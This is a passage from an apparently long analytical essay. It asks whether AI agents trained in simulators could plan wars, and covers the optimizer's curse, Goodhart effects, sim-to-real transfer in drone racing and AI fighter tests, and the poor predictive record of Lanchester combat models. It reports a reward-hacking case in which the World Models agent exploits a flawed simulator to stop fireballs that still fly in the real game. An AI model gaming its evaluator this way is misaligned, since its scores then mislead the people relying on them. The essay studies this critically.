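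The guarantee also requires the model to be accurate in every state that the plan might reach. Kearns and Singh call a state "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough. In their proof, the number of visits needed rises at least with the fourth power of the number of states and of the number of steps, so doubling either one multiplies it by at least 16. An agent may need far fewer visits in practice. Kearns and Singh also assume that the agent can always see which state it is in, which generals often cannot do, and they concede that this assumption may be impractical.

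An untried strategy is likely to lead to states that nobody has visited. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma for data collected under one plan and used to judge another, with an added term for how much the two plans differ. A simulator built from records of past wars may therefore be accurate for plans that resemble the old ones but unreliable for new ones.

### The optimizer's curse

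An agent that scores many plans and takes the best faces a further problem. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are correct on average, because the highest estimate tends to belong to an option whose estimate was too high. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated on average. This gap shrinks as the true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to the paper's figures.

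In an invented example, an agent has a fast but poor simulator. The true values of its plans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The simulator's errors are also normally distributed and independent of the true values, with a standard deviation of 3.

The scores, which combine the two, have a spread of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average 4.86 spreads above the mean, so the best-looking plan scores about 15.4. Only a tenth of the variation in the scores comes from the true values, because 1² is a tenth of 1² + 3². The winning plan's true value is therefore, on average, a tenth of its score, or about 1.5.

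| Search | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 plans, poor simulator | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Best of 1,000,000 plans, poor simulator | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10 plans, no error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best of 1,000,000 plans, no error | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Choosing the best of a million plans with this simulator gives the same result as choosing the best of ten plans judged without error. The search still helps, since the result is three times as good as the agent would get from comparing ten plans in the same simulator. But an agent that took the winning score at face value would expect a result ten times better than it gets, and might start a war because of it.

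Making the simulator more accurate soon helps more than searching through more plans. Comparing a billion plans would raise the winner's true value only from 1.5 to about 1.9. Cutting the spread of the simulator's errors from 3 to 1 instead would raise it from 1.5 to about 3.4.

Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, an agent would multiply every score by a tenth. This corrects the inflated forecasts but doesn't change which plan the agent chooses, because all the scores shrink by the same proportion. The choice can change when the simulator is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with an error spread of 1, and an untried plan scores 10 with an error spread of 3. The familiar plan's score is halved to 1.5 and the untried plan's is cut to a tenth,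 which is 1, so the agent chooses the familiar plan.

To do any of this, the agent has to know how large the simulator's errors usually are. It can learn that only by comparing simulated results with real ones, so it is again limited by scarce feedback.

### When more search makes things worse

The million-plan example assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones rare enough to ignore. Errors in a real program may instead be heavy-tailed. For example, a bug or a bad formula might leave nearly all the scores about right but make a few far too high.

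The result is very different if the errors keep their spread of 3 but follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom. The best-looking of a million plans then scores about 240 on average but delivers about 0.02, hardly better than a plan picked at random. The best-looking of ten still delivers about 0.5. A search over a million plans selects the simulator's largest overestimate, so a shorter search would have found a better plan.

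El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this effect in general. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They find that the effect is weak when errors are normally distributed, but that with the heaviest-tailed errors, a higher score can go with a *lower* true value among the top candidates. By their rough rule for such cases, even a correlation of 0.9 between scores and true values is only enough to select the top 49% safely. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

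When errors have sufficiently thin tails, however, harder selection can raise the true value of the chosen plan without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves this for errors that are independent of the true values, provided there is no ceiling on how good a plan can be. But a planner can hardly know whether the tails are thin enough, because thousands of accurate predictions reveal little about the one score in a million that a wide search will pick out.

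Both results assume that errors are independent of true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and gives a case where choosing the highest score means choosing the lowest true value. Something similar could happen in war if the most reckless plans are also the hardest to simulate.

The million-plan example also assumed that each plan had its own separate error, but real plans for one war share assumptions. Suppose they all rely on a new aircraft that the simulator treats as invisible to enemy radar. If the radar can see it, and this lowers every plan's true value by 10, then with normal errors the best-looking plan still scores 15.4, but its true value is 1.5 − 10 = −8.5, where zero is the value of staying at peace. Searching a billion plans would raise that true value by about 0.4. Shrinking the scores would not help either, because it corrects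 for differences between plans and this mistake is the same for all of them. The mistake does not change the ranking of the plans, so it is harmless when a government is choosing among them, but not when it is deciding whether to fight at all.

Conventional tests of accuracy protect against these problems less than one might expect. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from a new way of making decisions, all but two of which used a model to estimate the gain. To test this practice, they built artificial data based on a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find jobs. No assignment in these data could beat a random one, yet the usual method estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published work.

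The model can produce such results even if it passes the standard checks for accuracy on held-out data and calibration, and was trained on randomly assigned cases. Its small errors do little harm on the historical assignments, but the search moves people into the combinations where those errors make the plan look best.

Bastani and colleagues prefer to judge a new policy only on past cases where chance produced the decision the policy would have made. After Bastani's group shared its criticism privately, the developers of one refugee-matching system used this kind of method to show real gains. So the system may well work, even though the model did not prove it. An untried war plan cannot be judged this way because it has no such past cases.

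### The agent that stopped the fireballs

A learning agent can run into these errors without anyone intending it. The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a video game where the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained an agent entirely inside the model.

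In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it disappear. None of this worked in the real game. The world model's predictions were wrong in situations unlike the ones in the recordings, and training had rewarded the agent for reaching those situations. Researchers call this model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) defines as using transitions the model misestimates to get artificially high rewards that do not transfer to the real environment.

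Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature, which made its flaws harder to exploit. They then tested each agent in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

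At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, regardless of what the agent did. The agent trained at this setting had the best score in the model and the worst in the real game, slightly below the 210 that random play achieves. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model, because the model was now harder than the game. Individual scores varied a lot, so the ranking of the better settings is uncertain, but agents trained at low temperatures clearly failed in the real game.

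Finding this fix required real trials, though, because choosing by simulated score alone would have selected the worst setting. Real trials were easy to run in a game, but a general with five candidate simulators could not fight 100 wars to test each one.

World models have improved greatly since 2018, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that improvement alone cannot fully remove the risk of a model ranking a worse plan above a better one. Suppose the agent can vary its plans freely by small amounts. Unless the model ranks all plans exactly as they would rank in reality, or rates them all equal, which makes it useless, it will put some pair in the wrong order rather than only failing to separate some plans. This remains true if the agent considers only plans close to the best. The proof covers environments with a limited number of states, all visible to the agent.

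Many of these reversals would be too small to matter, so the paper also gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large one. If the agent can tolerate reversals worth up to one step's full reward, the safe horizon is 1 + √(2/*d*) steps, or about 15 for *d* = 0.01. To plan 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, the agent would need a model about fifty times more accurate. This is again a guarantee against the worst case, so an agent might plan much further without harm, but it couldn't be sure of that in advance.

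### Short plans and penalties

The simplest remedy is to simulate less far ahead. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, describes a compromise in which the agent runs many short simulations, each starting from a state it has actually reached. It also recommends fresh real data and independent physical tests. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports on an agent that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright, the rewards the agent predicted were close to those it got. The paper suggests that the short horizon probably explains this, and that replanning may have helped too.

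Replanning suits a machine that can correct itself many times a second. In war, it would suit an artillery crew, who can see where the first shells land and adjust their aim. It helps little with the decision to invade, because a government cannot undo an invasion and choose again.

Another remedy is to lower a plan's score wherever the model is unsure. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several such methods. One of them, MOPO, in effect replaces each predicted reward with

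predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where the designers choose λ to set how cautious the agent should be. A related method, MOReL, discourages the agent from entering uncertain regions at all. To measure the uncertainty, designers can train several models on the same data and see where their predictions disagree.

This kind of caution would have blocked the fireball trick if the models had disagreed about it, but models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. The penalty also lowers the scores of good untried strategies, because the model's predictions are uncertain for them too. A model trained on the air war up to June 1943 would have had no data on raids using Window, the radar-jamming foil, so a heavy enough penalty would have ruled it out along with every bad new idea.

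Kearns and Singh's own algorithm takes the opposite approach. If it cannot get a good enough result in known states, it explores unknown ones, which makes sense where mistakes do little harm. *Beyond Conservatism* tries to combine the two approaches. Its agent chooses its final plan cautiously but uses some of its real experience to improve the model. In war, that experience would have to come from real fighting, but an agent with λ set high would mostly repeat what armies already do.

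### Many simulators instead of one

A strategy that a robot learns in simulation often performs worse in reality, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap. They commonly reduce it with domain randomization, which means training an agent across many simulators that differ in properties such as friction, weight or sensor delay. A trick that relies on an error in one simulator will probably fail in the others, so training favours strategies that work across the range. Engineers have trained racing drones and aircraft controllers this way.

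Domain randomization works best if reality lies somewhere within the range that the designers chose. A very wide range is safer, but it makes the agent prepare for many worlds that do not exist. Ha and Schmidhuber saw a version of this problem when they raised the temperature from 1.15 to 1.30 and the average real score fell from 1,092 to 753, though the scores also became less variable.

Policy analysts have a similar idea called exploratory modeling. Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguishes models that predict what a system will do from computational experiments that help people reason about a system with significant uncertainty. RAND published the work, and the US Army sponsored the research behind an earlier version, Bankes (1992), *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*. The analyst runs a model many times under different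 assumptions, and each run shows only what would follow if its assumptions held. The analyst then looks for a plan that does acceptably in most of the runs, even if it is not the best in any of them.

In *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems*, Bankes (2002) argues that some systems are so complex that no simpler model can predict their behaviour in detail. A plan tuned to the single best estimate of such a system is therefore tuned partly to the estimate's mistakes.

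A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how the choice of method can change which plan is chosen. The main uncertainty is how soon the enemy will reorganise after a surprise attack. The table gives each plan's chance of success.

| | Enemy reorganises in 1 week | In 4 weeks | In 12 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 10% | 75% | 95% | 60% |
| Steady plan | 45% | 55% | 65% | 55% |

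An analyst whose best estimate is 12 weeks would choose the bold plan, as would an agent trained by domain randomization to do well on average over the three cases. Someone who cared most about the worst case would choose the steady plan, which never falls below 45%. The average treats the three cases as equally likely, and there may be no evidence that they are. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* makes this objection to methods that start from a fixed model and fixed probabilities. Exploratory modeling lets an analyst postpone estimating the probabilities, but somebody has to estimate them, at least roughly, before choosing between these two plans.

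### Factors that nobody thought to vary

The table has a column for each speed at which the enemy might reorganise, but none for an enemy who learns the date of the attack in advance. If the enemy did learn it, both plans might have a 5% chance of success. If no analyst thought of the leak, neither the average nor the worst case in the table would reflect it, and 45% would wrongly appear to be the steady plan's minimum chance of success.

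All the remedies can fail when the modelers leave out a factor that matters. Domain randomization covers only the factors that the designers vary. A penalty for uncertainty works where the models disagree, but they may agree and still be wrong if they all lack the same factor. Exploratory modeling can show that a plan does well in every future the analysts tested, but this is weak evidence about the futures they left out.

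A superhuman agent would probably suffer less from this than people do, because it could think of more factors and test more combinations of them. Twenty factors with three settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations, far too many for a staff of analysts but possibly manageable for a machine with a fast simulator. Many surprises in war also come from factors that somebody had already thought of. Both sides in the Second World War had thought of radar-jamming foil before either used it, and a jet-powered Shahed had reportedly appeared months before Ukraine's new interceptors struggled against the jets. An agent that considered every such possibility and weighted each sensibly could avoid many defeats.

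But an agent still cannot work out an enemy's secret weapons from first principles, as Lee points out about Taiwan. It could include a range of imaginary ones, but the real weapon may behave like none of them. In that case all 3.5 billion runs leave the real weapon out, and their agreement is no evidence that it doesn't matter.

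## Has practice in simulation carried over to real races and air combat?

The surest way to find out what a simulator leaves out is to compare it with the real thing. This is practical in drone racing, where pilots watch video from an onboard camera as they steer small four-rotor drones through a course of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. A race is over in seconds and a crash rarely costs more than the drone, so a team can try a strategy, see what went wrong and fly again.

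### Fifty seconds of real flight

A group at the University of Zurich built Swift, a drone that raced at the level of human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). A small neural network receives estimates of the drone's position, speed and orientation, along with the position of the next gate, and returns commands for thrust and rotation. In the simulator, it earned rewards for approaching the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and lost points for crashing. A hundred simulated drones flew at once, and the first 100 million steps of practice took 50 minutes on one workstation.

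The simulator used equations to model the motors, propellers and battery. Aerodynamic forces are hard to derive from first principles, so the team fitted them to recordings of real flights on the race track, where a motion-capture system tracked the drone's exact position.

This was still not accurate enough. The team therefore let the trained network fly three full runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in all, and looked for two kinds of error. One was the gap between where the drone was and where its own sensors placed it, which grows at racing speed because the images blur. These errors were partly random, so the team fitted a statistical model that could generate fresh ones of the same kind. The other was the gap between the acceleration the simulator predicted and the real one. That gap was largely the same each time, so the corrected simulator used

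acceleration = value from the equations + average error in the five most similar recorded moments

drawing on 800 to 1,000 recorded samples. The network then practised for another 20 million steps. When the team repeated the whole procedure, the lap time changed by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of correction had caught nearly everything that mattered on this track.

Kaufmann's team also tested three other methods in simulation. One followed a precomputed path and was the fastest of all under ideal conditions. When the test included realistic errors in the physics or the sensors, none of the three completed a lap. The team acknowledges that this comparison was somewhat unfair, because the three methods were not given real data. With the same model of the sensor errors, they got further round the track, but only Swift finished it reliably.

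The figure of fifty seconds understates how much real flying went into Swift, because it leaves out the earlier flights used to fit the aerodynamic model. The group also recorded 483 laps by Swift during a week at the track, which gave them plenty of chances to notice faults. But the total is tiny compared with the practice in simulation, and any well-equipped laboratory could do that much flying.

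The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich. Three champions had a week to practise on the course, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It won 15 of 25 overall, and a racer evenly matched with its opponents would do at least that well about one time in five. The race and lap times are better evidence of Swift's advantage. It flew the fastest race by half a second, and over hundreds of laps it was faster on average and more consistent.

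Some of this advantage came from faster reactions. Swift reacts in about 40 milliseconds and an expert pilot in about 220, and Swift left the starting podium 0.12 seconds sooner on average. The humans had the advantage of a camera that refreshed four times as often. But Swift also flew differently. In the hardest manoeuvre, a downward half-loop through two gates, the humans were quicker at the beginning and the end but slower overall, because Swift turned more tightly. Kaufmann's team suggests that Swift optimises over a longer stretch of the course, while pilots plan about one gate ahead. Practice in a simulator produced a way of flying that the champions did not use and that worked in reality, which is a small example of what King hoped for.

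Swift lost four races by hitting the other drone, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. It had no information about its opponent. A pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift flew the same way whether it was ahead or behind. It had also not learned to recover from a crash, and a change in the lighting could have impaired its performance.

### Abu Dhabi

The researchers controlled the track, the hardware and the conditions in the Swift races, as the Dutch university TU Delft pointed out after its own drone won a tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The Abu Dhabi organisers supplied the drones and the course, banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track, and allowed only one forward-facing camera.

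In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) explain that the Delft team fitted a fairly simple simulator to recordings of fast flights. To measure how the drone resists rotation, the team removed its propellers and threw it so that it spun. During training, they varied most of the simulator's settings by 40% or 50%, a technique called domain randomization. The resulting network was small enough to run on the drone's flight controller, where it sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

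Real flights exposed several problems that the simulator lacked. An early network switched the motors between minimum and maximum power so violently that they overheated. The simulator's equations ignored heat, so training had not discouraged this until the team added a penalty for abrupt commands. Hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit, and the faulty readings caused crashes until the team had the drone use its own predictions instead. A loose camera cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. After a crash or repair, the camera often pointed in a slightly different direction, so the team would fly a lap with one of its safer networks and use the known shape of the gates to work out the new angle.

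Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks, some fast and some cautious, and ran each one 100 times in simulation. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not reproduce the drone's mistakes in judging its position from images. So the simulator was better at predicting how well a strategy would do if it worked than at predicting whether it would work, and a general would probably care more about whether it would work.

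In the knockout tournament, the Delft drone beat three former world champions. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, and neither opponent completed the course. Neither drone has a finishing time for the final. Three races is a small sample, but the difference in speed was large, since the fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.71 seconds.

Other teams with the same type of drone did much worse. Two of them failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entrant's system, which reached a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the main time trial, while the Delft drone reached about 100 km/h. The Delft drone also had trouble when other drones shared the track. In a race between four autonomous drones, it caught up with a slower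 one, could not detect it and flew into it.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Unlike a gate on a race course, an opposing pilot tries to spoil the agent's plan. In 2019 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, with close-range dogfighting as its test problem. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other, and the winner then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agent won all five matches, according to The Washington Times (2024), but nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Part of its margin may have come from manoeuvres that no air force would allow in training.

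More than two years passed before ACE's agents flew a real jet, the X-62A. This two-seat F-16 can imitate other aircraft and carries a safety pilot who can take over. In December 2022 it made 12 flights, shared between ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme. According to the laboratory, engineers could revise an agent using data from one flight and fly it again within hours. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The opponents and weapons in these flights were simulated.

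ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with errors in the simulator, so the number doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap, but it does suggest that moving from simulation to real flight took a good deal of work.

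In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacking ones, and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to take control during the dogfights. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air and says they continued in 2024.

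The flights showed that an agent could manoeuvre safely close to another fighter. They are weak public evidence that it could win, because neither DARPA nor the Air Force said who won. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying the previous December that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test" in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed fighters. He did not say whether he meant real or simulated flights. He attributed the advantage to reaction time, which is a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and far less for the machine. If he is right, the agent could win by carrying out familiar tactics faster.

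Sweden tested an agent at longer range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. The agent, Centaur, from the German company Helsing, flew three times in a Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third flight it faced a crewed Gripen D. Saab (2025), which makes the Gripen, says the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off data from outside command and control. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire.

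The missiles were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), and both fighters had support from a radar aircraft. A Helsing executive told reporters that Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours of simulation. Saab's chief innovation officer, himself a test pilot, said a human was no longer certain to beat such an opponent. Saab and Helsing have a product to sell, though, and did not publish a score.

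The X-62A's agents relied heavily on simulated sensor data until recently, which is a serious limitation given how many of the racing drones' troubles came from their sensors. In April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38, a training jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) says that installing the company's agents in the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months.

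| Test | Real flights | Opponent | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | None | Human pilot in a simulator | Simulated |
| X-62A, December 2022 | 12, shared by two programmes | Simulated | Simulated |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Part of ACE's 21 | Crewed F-16 | Heavily simulated |
| Gripen E, 2025 | 3 | Crewed Gripen D, on the third flight | Real sensors |
| X-62A, April 2026 | 8 | T-38 trainer | Real infrared sensor |

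The tests grew more realistic with each step, but there were still few of them. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. An intercept is also easier than a fight, since the agent only has to steer into a good position.

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The jet is one of a group of converted F-16s that DARPA will use to test several agents at once. James Valpiani, the programme's manager, said that many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare".

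### Waymo and the sceptics

Lee used Waymo's taxis as evidence against King. By 2021 the company's software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation, which Understanding AI equates to about 25,000 lifetimes of driving for a typical American, and 20 million miles on real roads, or about 25 lifetimes. Lee argued that Waymo's cars still did not seem to be superhuman drivers. They had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers and firefighters, and they did not yet take passengers on freeways without a driver. The difficulty on the road is mostly other people. To simulate an officer directing traffic, Lee wrote, a programmer would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as his body.

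Waymo has since begun freeway service, so that example is out of date. The word "superhuman" was open to dispute even when Lee used it, since he also reported that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. But the cars were less versatile than an ordinary driver, who can work out what an officer's wave means without having practised it. An agent planning a war would need both safety and versatility, and a long record of safe driving in ordinary conditions is little evidence of how well a system will handle unusual ones.

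Lee's point about data has held up better. He thinks Waymo's simulator is good because the company can check it against tens of millions of miles of real driving. The freeway service does not refute him, because Waymo kept driving on real roads as well as in simulation, and the improvement could have come from either.

Swift needed less than a minute of flight for its final correction, while Waymo's simulator drew on 20 million miles of driving. The difference comes from their surroundings. Swift flew one course with fixed gates, but Waymo has to predict drivers, cyclists and pedestrians on streets that change every day. The vehicles don't explain the difference, since a car's motion in city traffic is, if anything, easier to model than that of a drone that pulls five times its own weight in a turn.

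### How far is a campaign from a race?

The drones and fighters succeeded under favourable conditions. Engineers already knew most of the physics, so real flights only had to correct errors in the equations. A campaign planner can also calculate how far a missile flies or how much fuel a division burns, but the larger uncertainties are about what people will do, such as whether a garrison surrenders or an ally joins in. No equation predicts these decisions well enough for fifty seconds of data to correct its remaining errors.

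The contests were also short, and the agents could correct themselves throughout. Swift's estimate of its position drifted as it flew, but it could correct the estimate whenever it recognised a gate. Its errors therefore had little time to build up in the way the simulation lemma allows. A military campaign lasts months and gives commanders poorer information for correcting their estimates, so a commander may believe for weeks that an enemy reserve has been destroyed when it has only moved.

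The most important condition was that the teams could try again. After the Delft drone crashed, its builders studied the recordings and changed the software. On the X-62A, a safety pilot was ready to take over before a mistake became fatal, so the team could learn from it. A government that launches an invasion has no comparable safeguard against its mistakes.

A political struggle is even less like a race. It may run for years, and the two sides can disagree afterwards about who won, so an agent may not even have a reliable score to learn from.

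However, many of the individual fights within a war resemble the successful cases, and an agent might win the war by winning those fights, without any new plan for the campaign. Suppose a war consists of 101 equal and independent fights, and practice in simulation raises one side's chance of winning each from 50% to 60%. That side then has a 98% chance of winning most of them. Detecting such a small edge would take hundreds of trials, so the side might not know it had one until the war was nearly over.

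The outcome of one real fight affects how the next is fought. A sensible enemy that keeps losing in the air would attack the airfields, hide, or move the fighting into cities. The agent would then need a simulator of the new kind of fight and real data to correct it.

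## How well have war games and combat models predicted real wars?

Armies and navies have long used combat models and war games to simulate wars they have not fought. A combat model is a set of equations or a program that computes the outcome of fighting from forces, weapons and terrain. In a war game, players make decisions for opposing sides in an invented conflict, and a referee or program decides the results. The referee often relies on a combat model, so the model's errors can carry over into the game's results however well people play.

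### Lanchester's square law

The best-known combat model is a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose that *R* red soldiers fight *G* green ones, and that each soldier puts enemies out of action at a constant rate, *r* for red and *g* for green. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes the equations as

*dR*/*dt* = −*gG*

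*dG*/*dt* = −*rR*

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays the same throughout the battle, where *R* and *G* are the sides' numbers and *r* and *g* are the effectiveness of each side's individual soldiers. A side's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, but only in proportion to each soldier's effectiveness.

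If 1,000 red soldiers fight 800 equally good green ones until one side has nobody left, *r* = *g*, so *R*² − *G*² stays at 1,000² − 800² = 360,000. When the last green soldier falls, *R*² is 360,000, so red has 600 soldiers left and has lost 400, half as many as green.

Green wins instead if red attacks in two groups of 500, one after the other. Green beats the first group with about 624 soldiers left, which is √(800² − 500²), and the second with about 374 left.

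The square law assumes that every soldier can find an enemy to shoot at. Lanchester's second law, the linear law, covers fights where they can't, such as artillery firing blindly into an area, where a smaller force is harder to hit. Strength then grows only in proportion to numbers, so if 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally good ones to the end, 200 survive. A logarithmic law assumes that a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. Under that law, two equally good forces shrink by the same proportion, and neither ever wipes out the other.

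### What Iwo Jima can and cannot settle

One of the first tests used the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. The Japanese garrison received no reinforcements and did not withdraw, which made the accounting simple. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) used daily figures for American landings and casualties, and needed Japanese numbers only for the start and end of the battle. It found that Lanchester's square law matched the American record. A later technical note, *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, reports that the law also closely fitted revised data.

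Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated Engel's test with modern computing. He started with 54,000 Americans against 21,500 Japanese, added 6,000 Americans on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth, and searched for the loss rates that best reproduced the number of Americans in action over 36 days, as measured by R² (1 is a perfect match). Engel's version had an R² of 0.9937, with each Japanese soldier about five times as effective as each American.

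But other laws also did well, and a fairly wide range of in-between models scored above 0.99. High scores were easier to get than they look, because every model received the true starting numbers and reinforcements. The law also assumes that the American loss rate is constant, but when Stymfal calculated the rate day by day, it varied a great deal and drifted downwards.

The choice of law matters for planning. The table shows American casualties under each law, calculated with Stymfal's best-fitting rates for that law, in two hypothetical landings where all the troops go ashore on the first day.

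| Law | Fit to the real battle (R²) | Casualties if 73,000 land | Casualties if 146,000 land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.994 | 18,300 | 8,300 |
| Linear | 0.903 | 21,700 | 21,700 |
| Logarithmic | 0.941 | 23,500 in 36 days | 47,000 in 36 days |

Doubling a force more than halves its casualties under the square law, leaves them unchanged under the linear law, and doubles them under the logarithmic law. The square law fits Iwo Jima best, so a commander planning a similar landing would have some reason to trust it, though it has fit other battles less well.

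### Fitting the last battle and predicting the next

Two large databases later gave researchers daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes, where Germany attacked in December 1944, and in the 1943 battle of Kursk. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, found that Lanchester's linear law fitted the Ardennes in all four versions of his analysis. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covered the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

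Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain the disagreement. Many models fit these battles about equally well, so small differences in method determine which one fits best. None of the three basic laws fitted particularly well. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, similarly found that a single constant attrition rate did not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign in the Korean War.

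Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, got considerably better fits by counting only the units that were fighting each day. The linear law then fit best. This result suggests that the equations describe something real about combat, but a planner does not know in advance which units will be fighting each day.

In all these tests, the analyst already has the casualty figures from a past battle and can choose rates to match them, but a planner has to supply the rates before the fighting starts. Bracken left the parameter for which side was attacking out of two of his models because it "is not generally known prior to warfare". The best-fitting values vary so widely between battles that MacKay calls the generalised equations "of little use in advance prediction" of a particular battle.

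He still defends the original model as a way to think. It shows why a large force should fight all at once and a small one should try to split its enemy, and that advice is useful even without accurate rates. He also points out that the law describes constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and people are unlikely to keep good records in those conditions.

The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) notes how little testing there has been compared with the amount of theory, and the imbalance persists. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) proposes another version of the equations and validates it on Iwo Jima and Kursk, more than seventy years after Engel.

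### The base of sand

Large military simulations contain far more than Lanchester's two equations, but many calculate losses with equations derived from them. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (RAND, 1991), Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal argued that the US Defense Department was coming to depend on combat models for decisions about forces and strategy while taking too little interest in whether the models were right. They said that money and attention went to technology, such as linking simulators into networks, while the content of many models had weak foundations, the "base of sand" in the title.

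They called for a sustained programme of research into combat itself, rather than an end to the department's modelling. The research would draw on history, exercises and experiments, and would treat the models' assumptions as scientific claims to test. The Kursk database, which followed in 1996, provided this kind of evidence, and the basic equations fit it poorly.

Their complaint is more serious for an agent that searches a million plans than for a staff that compares three. A staff officer will usually notice when a simulated division does something absurd, but the agent is likely to find such behavior and build a plan that depends on it, as happened with the fireballs.

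### A tactical school in Liverpool

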